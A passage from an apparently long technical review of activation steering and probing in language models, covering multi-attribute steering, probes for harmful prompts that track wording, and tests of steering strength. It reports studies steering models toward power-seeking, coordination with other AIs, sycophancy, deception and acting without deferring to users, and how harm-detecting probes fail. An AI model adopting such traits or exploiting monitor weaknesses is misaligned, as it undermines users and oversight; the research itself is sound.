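MAT-Steer and MSRS improve all three attributes in the first set of results but reduce helpfulness and coherence in the second. Each team's own method comes out best in its own tests. The unsteered scores differ between the two sets by about 0.3 points on every attribute, more than most of the effects of steering, so the prompts, template and judging instructions probably matter a lot. Ghasemi and colleagues used the same 500 prompts, template and judging instructions for all four systems. But they used a layer for MAT-Steer that its developers had chosen for a different version of Llama, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

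ORBIT's result is the most relevant to assistance, because verbosity fell by 0.2 points while helpfulness stayed the same. This suggests that steering can change length without changing helpfulness, at least on ordinary requests. It doesn't show that graded ratings are useful, because Ghasemi and colleagues computed ORBIT's directions from contrasting prompts rather than HelpSteer's ratings.

### Setting a position instead of adding a vector

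Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, so one that starts further along a direction also ends further along it. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, instead move every activation to a chosen position. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average activations for the high and low groups, and let $u$ be the difference between them, scaled to length 1. For a setting $\alpha$, parametrized steering computes

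$$t(\alpha) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,m_+ + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,m_-, \qquad x' = x + \bigl(u \cdot (t(\alpha) - x)\bigr)\,u$$

A setting of 1 moves the activation to the high group's average position along $u$, and −1 moves it to the low group's. In practice, Ogasawara and colleagues first find the range of settings over which a trait's score rises fairly steadily and relabel its ends as −1 and 1.

When two directions overlap, setting the second trait can partly undo the first, so only the trait set last is sure to have its intended value. Suppose an activation starts at $(0,0)$, and the goal is a position of 1 along the earlier helpfulness direction and 0 along the verbosity direction. Setting helpfulness first gives $(1,0)$, which has a position of 0.6 along verbosity. Setting verbosity to 0 then gives $(0.64, -0.48)$, which reduces the helpfulness position to 0.64. In the reverse order, the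 activation ends at $(1,0)$, with helpfulness at 1 and verbosity at 0.6.

Ogasawara and colleagues found the same order dependence in Llama 2 7B. They steered for power-seeking and for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, two traits whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. As they changed the coordination setting, the power-seeking score had a standard deviation of 1.49 if they set power-seeking first, 0.14 if they set it second, and 2.17 with ordinary steering.

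Their orthogonal version removes the order dependence. It writes the relevant part of the activation as a combination of the steering vectors,

$$x = z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + \text{remainder}$$

and sets $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately. Changing one doesn't affect the other, so the order cannot matter. For power-seeking, the standard deviation was 1.11 in both orders. This is better than ordinary steering, but much worse than parametrized steering with power-seeking set second.

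The worked example suggests one reason some interference remains. Setting $z_1 = 1$ for helpfulness and $z_2 = 0$ for verbosity gives $(1,0)$ in either order, which still has a position of 0.6 along the verbosity direction. The method changes how it measures and sets each trait, but the steering vectors still overlap. Positions of exactly 1 and 0 would require the longer vector $(1, -0.75)$.

Gaps in the data are another likely reason. Without steering, the model gave the sycophantic answer to 85% of one set of questions and the warm answer to 61.5% of another. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophantic share to 46% and the warm share to 26.5%. When Ogasawara and colleagues also steered toward warmth, the warm share rose to only 30% with ordinary steering and 43% with the orthogonal parametrized method, while the sycophantic share was 51.5% with both methods. Their plots contain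 very few training examples that are warm but not sycophantic. A dataset with few short, helpful responses would likewise make it hard to separate assistance from length.

### Perpendicular vectors with shared effects

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still change the same behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) computed vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. The largest reported cosine between any two was 0.086. Yap then steered a Qwen model on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help.

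Adding any of the five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user. The table gives effects in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The last column shows each vector's effect on the trait it was meant to change.

| Vector added | Asked the user nothing | Number of other tool calls | Intended trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
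| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | −0.52 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect one tendency, to act independently instead of deferring to the user. But a run with no tool calls still counts as one in which the model asked the user nothing, so the two effects of 1.29 may partly reflect a model that had stopped acting. The evidence is better for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which also clearly increased other kinds of tool calls. Their effects still differed somewhat. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, whereas the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, led mostly to web searches.

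The small cosines are also less informative than they seem because most of the vectors act at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine was −0.065. The probes behind these two vectors predicted their labels about equally well, but only the tool-use vector clearly increased the number of other tool calls.

A little calculus explains how perpendicular vectors can have a common effect. Let $q(x)$ be the strength of some behavior, such as acting without asking. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ changes it by about

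$$\Delta q \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla q$$

where $\nabla q$ is the direction in which the behavior increases fastest. If $\nabla q = (1, 1)$, the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both raise $q$ by $\alpha$. With five perpendicular vectors, each can have a cosine of 0.45 with the same $\nabla q$. Whether a helpfulness vector also raises danger depends on its angle to the gradient for danger, and its angle to the danger vector may be quite different.

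Researchers therefore need to steer along each vector and rate every attribute of the responses, so that they can correct for side effects. Suppose the helpfulness vector raises helpfulness by 1 point and danger by 0.5, while the danger vector raises danger by 1 point and helpfulness by 0.2. If the effects add linearly, adding 1.11 times the helpfulness vector and subtracting 0.56 times the danger vector would raise helpfulness by 1 point and leave danger unchanged.

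Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, computed vectors for the language of the response, compliance with harmful requests and conciseness in four models. The vectors were approximately perpendicular. Adding the language vector and one of the others, each at a layer that suited it, changed both attributes, and combining all three worked to some extent. Combinations became less reliable as the cosine between the vectors rose. Kang and colleagues didn't test compliance and conciseness as a pair, the combination that would come closest to separating assistance from length.

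### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together

For risky requests, the most important attributes of a response are how helpful, harmless and honest it is. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a method called AMBS that steers for all three. It makes three copies of the model's final activation, adds a learned shift $\Delta_i$ to each, and computes next-token probabilities from every copy. A weighted combination of the three then determines the next token. During training, a consistency term penalizes the squared distances between the copies.

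On Llama 2 7B, AMBS had an average score of 56.5% across its three measures, against a comparison figure of 55.1%. The published formulas suggest why the gain might be small. Each shift depends only on learned parameters, so it is the same for every prompt and every token. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, combining the three copies gives

$$p \propto \exp\Bigl(W_o\bigl(x + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \Delta_i\bigr)\Bigr)$$

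where $W_o$ is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each token. This is the same as ordinary steering with one fixed vector at the last layer, which raises or lowers each token's score by a constant amount. It could make cautious words more likely in general, but it has no means of applying more caution to a dangerous request than to a safe one.

The training data also limit what the method can learn about assistance. Kashyap and colleagues use a different dataset for each objective, so no response has ratings for all three. For harmlessness, they turn each label into a short target text, either a safe refusal or a compliant answer. The model therefore learns to be harmless by refusing, and the data for this objective contain no safe completions.

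Jiang and colleagues also test helpfulness and safety on separate prompts. With MSRS, Llama 3's win rate on general instructions rose from 12% to 36%, and its score for refusing unsafe requests rose from 0.49 to 0.53. A model could improve both scores by getting better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, without giving more useful answers to risky requests.

A better dataset would rate several responses to the same risky request for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It would need pairs of safe and dangerous answers that are equally helpful. It would also need refusals that give the real reason and refusals that falsely claim the model lacks the ability, because these can be equally harmless and unhelpful but differ in honesty.

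## Testing whether a direction tracks wording or assistance

Even separate ratings for helpfulness, danger and length leave out much of what differs between responses. Refusals share phrases such as "I can't help with that". Safe completions often follow a template, such as a warning, general advice and then an offer to say more. Full answers tend to be long and contain numbered steps. A direction that only detected these features could rank nearly every response in a dataset correctly, but it would fail on unusual combinations, such as a complete answer that opens with an apology.

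The best evidence on how often this happens comes from research on harmful prompts, where wording and harm are confounded in much the same way.

### Probes that learned the form of harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) as detectors of malicious prompts. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and read the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The probes' accuracy was consistently above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

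They then trained probes on harmless Alpaca prompts and one of two malicious datasets and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Malicious training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
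| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each new dataset is either all harmless or all harmful, so a probe that classified every prompt as harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench. The ForbiddenQuestions probes came close to doing that. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because any threshold would have flagged a larger share of the harmful prompts if they had generally scored higher.

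Three further experiments suggest what the probes had learned. In the first, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on prompts from its training datasets, and usually above 95%. Words were therefore enough to separate the datasets, although the probes might still have used something else. Probes on the first layer's activations, where a model has done little to combine words into meanings, were also 94–98% accurate in a similar test.

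In the second, more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each malicious prompt with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8–37% of these cleaned prompts correctly, flagging the rest as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change their sentence form. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, even though they were harmless before and after the paraphrase.

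In the third, the probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on trigger words and on the typical form of malicious instructions.

The cleaned prompts are somewhat unnatural. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that look or sound like the original terms, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might process such a phrase as a misspelling of the original, so the odd wording could explain some of the errors. It wouldn't explain the errors on XSTest, which contains ordinary questions.

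When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models zero-shot whether prompts were harmful, the models were 96.5–100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The same models could recognize harmful prompts that the probes missed, which supports the view that the probes were at fault. This evidence is weaker for the cleaned prompts, because the zero-shot figures cover only the original datasets, on which a model that reacted to alarming words could also do well.

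### Harm signals that transfer

In April 2026, Llorente-Saguer reported much better transfer in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. He tested 12 small models from four families, with three versions per family: a base model, a chat model and a chat model without its refusal direction. For each model, he fitted a direction to 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts.

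He first removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no better than guessing.

With the punctuation removed, the best method for fitting a direction had an average AUROC of 0.982. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two harmful datasets not used in the fitting, its average ranged from 0.961 to 0.979, depending on whether the harmless prompts came from Alpaca or XSTest. Removing the refusal direction from a chat model changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

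A perplexity control, which scores each prompt by how improbable its words are to the model, reached only 0.515 to 0.667, so the direction probably does more than separate strange text from ordinary text. However, perplexity is an easy baseline to beat, since a random direction reached 0.542 to 0.741 and did better than perplexity in eight of the 12 models.

Prompt length could explain the random direction's success. In the main analysis, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens in a prompt, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a large value. For values from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 tokens and 2.5 for 100. The baselines did not include prompt length. But length probably doesn't explain the main result, because directions fitted to the last token alone, which avoid this bias, had an average AUROC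 of 0.993 on the four chat models.

The method of reading activations also changed the direction. On the same prompts, the direction from the largest values and the direction from the last token were about 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.3), but each had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on activations read by the other method. Several different directions can therefore detect harm, and a high AUROC does not identify which one the model uses.

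Researchers reported in 2025 that a refusal direction extracted from prompts in one language can also control refusals in other languages. This would be surprising if the direction only detected particular words.

### How both results can hold

The training data probably explain most of the disagreement. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval consist of questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. A probe could separate the groups by detecting questions, or even just a final question mark. It would then classify the instructions in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, which is roughly what happened.

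Llorente-Saguer's two training groups both consist mainly of instructions, so sentence form was much less useful for telling them apart. The held-out harmful prompts are also mostly instructions, so his results don't show whether the directions would work on harmful questions. Form may still have played a part. The directions separated harmful prompts from XSTest slightly better than from Alpaca, although XSTest is supposed to be harder. Many XSTest prompts are questions, which may have made them easier to tell apart from harmful instructions.

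The choice of measure can also account for some of the gap between the two studies. Suppose harmless prompts have an average projection of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, with the threshold at 1. If a new dataset lowers every projection by 1.5, the harmful prompts average 0.5 and the probe misses most of them, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does. Such a shift does not explain the probes that flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

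Activations can thus contain a lot of information about harm even when a direction fitted to them mostly tracks form. The same could happen with assistance, and the risk may be greater because a model's refusals often begin in nearly the same way. Researchers have to test each direction separately, because good results for one are weak evidence about another fitted to different data.

### Six tests for reliance on wording

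**Holding out requests, topics and templates gives a stricter test than a random split.** A random split puts responses with the same template in both the training and test data, so a direction can look accurate because it tracks the template.

Suppose a researcher generates responses with eight system prompts. Four of the prompts lead the model to supply the requested content and four lead it to withhold it, and each prompt gives its responses a distinctive style. In the activations, each style has its own coordinate, which is 1 for responses in that style and 0 for the rest. A weak assistance coordinate averages 0.2 for responses that supply the content and 0 for those that don't, with a standard deviation of 1.

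With plenty of data, the difference in means has a weight of 0.25 on each helpful style, −0.25 on each unhelpful one and 0.2 on assistance. The two groups' average projections are 0.29 and −0.25, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.2. A threshold halfway between the averages gives an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.27}{0.2}\right) \approx 91\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now hold out one helpful style and one unhelpful style. The new direction has no weight on the held-out styles, so only the assistance coordinate can separate their responses. Their average projections are 0.04 and 0, and accuracy falls to

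$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.2}\right) \approx 54\%$$

A drop of this kind counts as a failure, because the direction contains some information about assistance but far less than the 91% suggests.

Holding out topics is useful too, but the remaining topics can still share words with the held-out one. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to recognize questions about six topics politically sensitive in China, leaving out one topic at a time. At the best layer, average accuracy on the omitted topic was 94–100% in eight models. This is good evidence that the probes did not just memorize single topics. But the sensitive questions all relate to China, and the control questions are about other subjects, so a probe that detected references to China might also score well.

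One test is to paraphrase the responses, changing the phrases and sentence forms but keeping the content and length. A direction that tracks assistance should give nearly the same projection for both versions. The researcher can compare the typical change in projection with the gap between neighboring levels of assistance. If partial and full compliance are 0.15 apart and paraphrasing typically moves a response by 0.2, the direction can't reliably tell them apart. The paraphrases need to cover every level, since a direction might be stable on full answers but react strongly to the wording of refusals.

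The paraphrase also has to change the suspected feature. The paraphrased system prompts in *ALTSTEER*, for example, still instructed the model to make explained refusals longer than bare ones.

**Length matching.** The researcher compares only responses of about the same length, for example by grouping them into narrow bands of token count and checking the ranking within each band. The direction fails if it ranks the levels correctly overall but not within the bands. The test set should also include long refusals that supply nothing and short answers that supply everything. Some levels rarely produce responses of a given length, so the researcher may need to request them. Truncating long answers is risky because it can remove the part that helped.

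Changing a few words can remove most of the help from an answer while keeping its form. In a bread recipe, "bake at 220 degrees for 35 minutes" could become "bake at a suitable temperature for a suitable time". The projection onto the direction should then fall. If it doesn't, the direction probably tracks the form of a recipe, much as the probes in *False Sense of Security* kept flagging prompts after the harm was removed. Replacing the details with wrong ones is a harder test, because if the model hasn't learned the right baking time, it can't represent the wrong one as less helpful.

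The opposite edit changes the wording and keeps the help, for example by adding "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" before a complete answer. Together, the two edits make it possible to cross wording with assistance:

| Opening | Content supplied | Content withheld |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how" | Ordinary full answer | Empty promise |
| "I'm sorry, I can't" | Refusal followed by a full answer | Ordinary refusal |

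If all four cells contain the same number of examples, the effect of the opening cancels out when we subtract one column's mean from the other's. A direction extracted from other data fails this test if the empty promise scores higher on it than the answer that begins with an apology.

Balancing the data does not help if the labels depend on the wording. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used 1,280 logical arguments that combined valid and invalid reasoning with true and false conclusions. The direction for valid arguments still had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 with a direction for true statements, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for a control task that used the same words.

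The models may represent the two ideas similarly. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own answers rather than the correct answers. One Qwen model wrongly accepted about 33% of invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 2% of those with false ones. Its "valid" group therefore contained too many true conclusions, which could have increased the similarity. A judge model that gives lower scores to apologetic answers would unbalance a crossed dataset for assistance in the same way.

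One test compares the direction with a simple predictor that sees only words and length, such as a naive Bayes classifier. The test extends the text-only control for regressions to held-out templates. The direction fails if the predictor does just as well on those templates.

A direction and a word-based predictor can be equally accurate for different reasons, so the most useful responses for comparing them are those the word-based predictor gets wrong. If it is right on 950 of 1,000 responses, the researcher can check the direction on the other 50. A direction that makes mostly the same mistakes probably relies on the same cues. Some of the 50 may be mislabeled, so someone should read them first to check the labels.

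Frank's study shows why probes should be compared with ones trained on randomly shuffled labels. In all nine models, his probes separated 24 sensitive questions from 24 control questions with 100% accuracy on the training data. Probes for food versus technology and for geography versus music also reached 100% on the two models he used for control tests. On one of those models, probes trained on shuffled labels reached 100% in all but the earliest layers, as expected with only 48 examples and thousands of coordinates. On held-out questions, accuracy was about 50% with shuffled labels and 73–100% with the real ones.

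A direction fails the shuffled-label test if shuffled labels do about as well as real ones. Passing shows only that the direction did not come from overfitting. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to wording as well as to assistance, so a direction that tracks only refusal phrases will pass easily.

A more demanding version shuffles scores only among responses that have the same template and similar lengths. This preserves the link between template and score but removes any finer information about assistance. If a direction fitted to the shuffled scores predicts the real ones as well as the original direction does, the original probably tracks little more than template and length. The method needs templates that produce more than one level of assistance, because otherwise shuffling changes nothing.

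### Projecting out nuisance directions

If a direction fails because of a known feature, such as length, the researcher can try to remove that feature. Ridge residualization does this for several features at once. Frank used it to protect abilities such as mathematics and coding when removing a direction for political sensitivity. For each ability, he took the activations on eight example prompts and calculated their average and their main axis of variation. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $A$. A ridge regression then finds the combination of columns closest to the original direction $v$, and the method subtracts it:

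$$w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top v, \qquad v_{\text{clean}} = v - A w$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable when some columns are nearly parallel. With a single column of length 1, the method leaves $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the overlap, which is about 1% at Frank's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$. He then removes the remainder in a further step. Unlike the covariance adjustment of García-Ferrero and colleagues, this method requires the researcher to choose which directions to remove.

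For degree of assistance, the columns could represent length, refusal phrases and common templates. The researcher would estimate the length column by comparing long and short responses that help equally.

There is good evidence that this kind of removal can work when the nuisance is known exactly. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. These directions had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Their steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for directions from balanced data. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

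A researcher has to estimate the nuisance direction, and a poor estimate can remove part of the assistance signal. Suppose the first coordinate is assistance, the second is length, and the direction to clean is $(1, 0.6)$. Cleaning with the correct length direction, $(0, 1)$, gives $(1, 0)$. But if the long examples also gave more assistance, the estimated length direction might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Cleaning then gives about $(0.35, -0.26)$, which has lost 65% of its assistance component and now points toward shorter responses. Frank's eight prompts per ability seem too few to estimate a nuisance direction well. In the same study, he recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions, after one cosine similarity fell from 0.83 with eight pairs to 0.06 with 120.

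His own results give little evidence of how much cleaning helps. Cleaning reduced the overlap with the protected abilities from about 7% to almost zero. But in the one model where he compared the original and cleaned directions, they led to identical refusal rates, possibly because there was little overlap to remove.

Removing one direction may also leave other traces of the same feature. Llorente-Saguer removed the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts from last-token activations and then fitted a new direction, which still had an average AUROC of 0.78. Likewise, activations could still contain information about length after a researcher removes a length direction, and a new fit might pick it up. The cleaned direction therefore needs the same tests as the original.

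Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't require the researcher to name the nuisance. It finds directions along which one class of activations lies far from the overall average and the other classes do not, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies within them. On the data dominated by one topic, the resulting direction had a steering score of 0.543 and a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The method can suppress topic because the other classes also vary in topic. It would probably keep the direction of a phrase that occurs only in refusals, because the other levels of assistance would not vary along it.

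### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose another repair, which uses the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. They score each feature by the difference between its average strengths in two groups of examples, divided by its variance within the groups. They then multiply the strengths of the highest-scoring features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, rebuild the activations and compute the direction from the rebuilt activations.

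For the difference in means, the effect is easy to calculate. The method adds back the part of each activation that the autoencoder can't reproduce, so with $m = 1$ nothing changes. In general, the new direction is

$$r' = r + (m-1)\sum_{j \in K} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

where $K$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average strength and $d_j$ is its direction. The original direction $r$ is still there in full. The method does not remove any noise, but makes the selected features large enough to outweigh it.

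On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of steering with the mean difference by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech but not refusal or assistance. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is a single response. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of $m$ and the number of selected features. If they used the test prompts to choose the best combination, part of the gain could be luck.

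The method is designed for random noise, and it could amplify a consistent difference in wording. Suppose a feature for refusal phrases has an average strength of 4 in refusals and 0 in answers, while a feature for useful detail averages 0 in refusals and 1 in answers. If both features have the same variance, the refusal feature gets the higher score. If the method then selects only that feature and multiplies it by 10, the difference in refusal phrases grows from 4 to 40, while the difference in useful detail stays at 1.

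A researcher could instead choose the features from crossed data, where refusal phrases are equally common at every level of assistance, so features that respond only to those phrases would score low. The researcher could also read the texts that activate each selected feature most strongly and drop features that respond mainly to stock phrases. These steps work only if the autoencoder has separate features for the phrases and the help. If a single feature responds to both, the researcher can't amplify or drop one without the other.

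## Testing whether steering changes assistance by degrees

A direction can pass every check for wording effects and rank responses correctly by how much they help, yet have no effect on what the model writes. Later layers may not use the direction, or may be affected only when an activation passes some threshold along it. Testing this requires steering the model and rating its responses.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows that a direction can predict a behaviour accurately yet have little effect when used for steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in means and the logistic-regression weights both separated honest from deceptive texts perfectly on held-out examples. Bajwa and Poesio then steered the model as it read honest transcripts and asked it whether the assistant had been deceptive. For both directions, a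 strength of 1 covered the distance between the two groups' average projections. At a strength of 2, the difference in means shifted the model's answers by 1.53 times the usual gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while the regression weights shifted them by only 0.13 times that gap.

### Setting up the experiment

The experiment needs requests that weren't used to compute the direction or choose the layer, preferably on new topics. Some of them should get mid-scale answers without steering, because steering can't lower the rating of a bare refusal or raise the rating of a full answer. Bajwa and Poesio steered only examples that lacked the target behavior, and negative steering strengths had no consistent effect.

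Bajwa and Poesio used seven strengths: −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. For assistance, a sensible unit of strength is the gap in average projection between two neighboring levels, so that a strength of 1 should change the rating by about one level. The number of responses matters as much as the number of strengths. Bajwa and Poesio averaged 24 responses for each direction and strength. If ratings on a four-level scale have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.29, so a change of a quarter of a level would be too small to distinguish from noise. With 200 responses per strength, the standard error falls to 0.10.

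Raters who don't know the steering strength should score assistance, harm and coherence separately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* provides a good example. A judge model rated the target trait and coherence separately from 0 to 100, and the researchers chose the layer and strength with the best trait score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The judge also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could check whether the ranking of strengths depended on the rating scale. In a study of assistance, the judge would pick the response that supplied more of what the user asked for.

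Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change a model's text, so the experiment also needs a control, usually a random direction of equal length applied at the same layer and strengths. With 4,096 coordinates, its cosine similarity with the direction under test is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. This control is fairly weak, because activations may hardly vary along a random direction and later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter control shuffles the labels on the same responses, takes the difference in means, and rescales it to the same length.

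The researcher should also compare steering with prompting, using one system prompt for each level of assistance. For example, a prompt that asks for a general outline without details should produce partial answers. These responses show which levels the model can produce. If prompts reliably produce partial answers and steering never does, the problem is in the direction or in how it is applied.

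### Four possible outcomes

The table shows invented results for the same set of requests, with assistance rated from 1 to 4 and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Assistance at −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Coherence at −2, 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 88, 92, 87 |
| Jump | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 90, 92, 88 |
| No change | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 91, 92, 90 |
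| Collapse of coherence | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 15, 92, 10 |

A direction that represents a scale of assistance should change assistance steadily as the steering strength changes. If assistance jumps instead, the researcher can test more strengths between 0 and 1, because a steep slope would look like a jump at this spacing. If the jump remains, the direction works as a switch. If assistance doesn't change, the direction may have no causal effect, or the layer or strengths may have been wrong. When the output becomes incoherent, ratings of assistance and harm both fall, so the steering can look safe, as may have happened with SafeSteer.

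Real results can combine these outcomes. When Bajwa and Poesio steered toward sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) on arithmetic questions, the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 1, the average sycophancy rating jumped from near 1 to 9.42 out of 10, while coherence fell from 9.21 to 4.17. At a strength of 2, coherence was 1.00, the lowest possible score.

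A steady rise in the average rating can also be misleading, because it can occur even when no single response changes gradually. Suppose the response to each request switches from a bare refusal (rated 1) to a full answer (rated 4) at some threshold strength, and the thresholds are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The average ratings at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are then 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4, which form a straight line although no response is rated 2 or 3. The researcher therefore needs to follow each request across strengths and count how many responses receive each rating.

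Loss of coherence may not be visible in single responses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares adding a fixed vector at every token with methods that change only tokens whose projections fall below a threshold. With Llama 3.3 70B under instructions to deceive, all the methods raised honesty to about 62–77 and kept coherence at about 87–89 in single responses. But over conversations of several turns, the fixed vector made the text much more repetitive than the selective methods did. It also reduced general capabilities the most.

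### What predicts steering success

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether the separation between positive and negative examples in the training activations predicts how well a direction steers. They used 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. For each behavior, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 rate the steered responses. The separation explained almost none of the variation in how strongly the responses showed the behavior ($R^2 = 0.002$, $p = 0.756$). With 50 behaviors, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

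Bas and Novak describe this separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the two groups of examples, so it is unclear what it measured. The trait scores would show how well the prompts brought out the behavior, not how the activations are arranged.

Braun, whose thesis became public in February 2026, did find predictors of how reliably steering works. He steered Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about assistant behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. The second finding seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's result.

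The conflict may come from the measures. Suppose one behavior has the activation differences $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and another has $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both have the mean difference $(1,0)$, so its length doesn't distinguish them, but the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the mean is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second. Braun also used a discriminability index, which normally divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them, while a raw gap ignores the spread. The outcomes differed too, and choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a full response that shows the behavior.

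For assistance, a researcher can subtract a partial answer's activation from a full answer's for each request, then calculate the cosine similarity between each difference and the mean of all the differences. Because each difference is part of the mean, even unrelated differences of equal length would have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with it, or 0.1 for $n = 100$ requests. Comparing each difference with the mean of the others removes this effect. High agreement would be a good reason to run the steering experiment, but not a substitute for it. Braun also found that seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works.

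When Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait ratings typically rose to a peak at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For one persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed. A researcher who tested only high strengths could conclude that a direction has no effect, or the opposite effect, when it works well at lower strengths.

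In their comparison with prompting the same model, steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 compared with 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for public figures (51.4 compared with 89.1). Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average covers all trials, which may include very high strengths, so steering at a well-chosen strength would probably be more coherent.

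Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a disposition but can't supply knowledge. If so, steering along a direction for assistance might make a model more willing to share what it knows without helping it answer questions beyond its knowledge. The test should therefore use requests that the model answers fully when prompted to. Bas and Novak also treated ratings as missing when the judge refused to give one. In a study of assistance, a judge might refuse most often to rate detailed, harmful answers, which would remove responses from the top of the scale.

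### Readout against behavior

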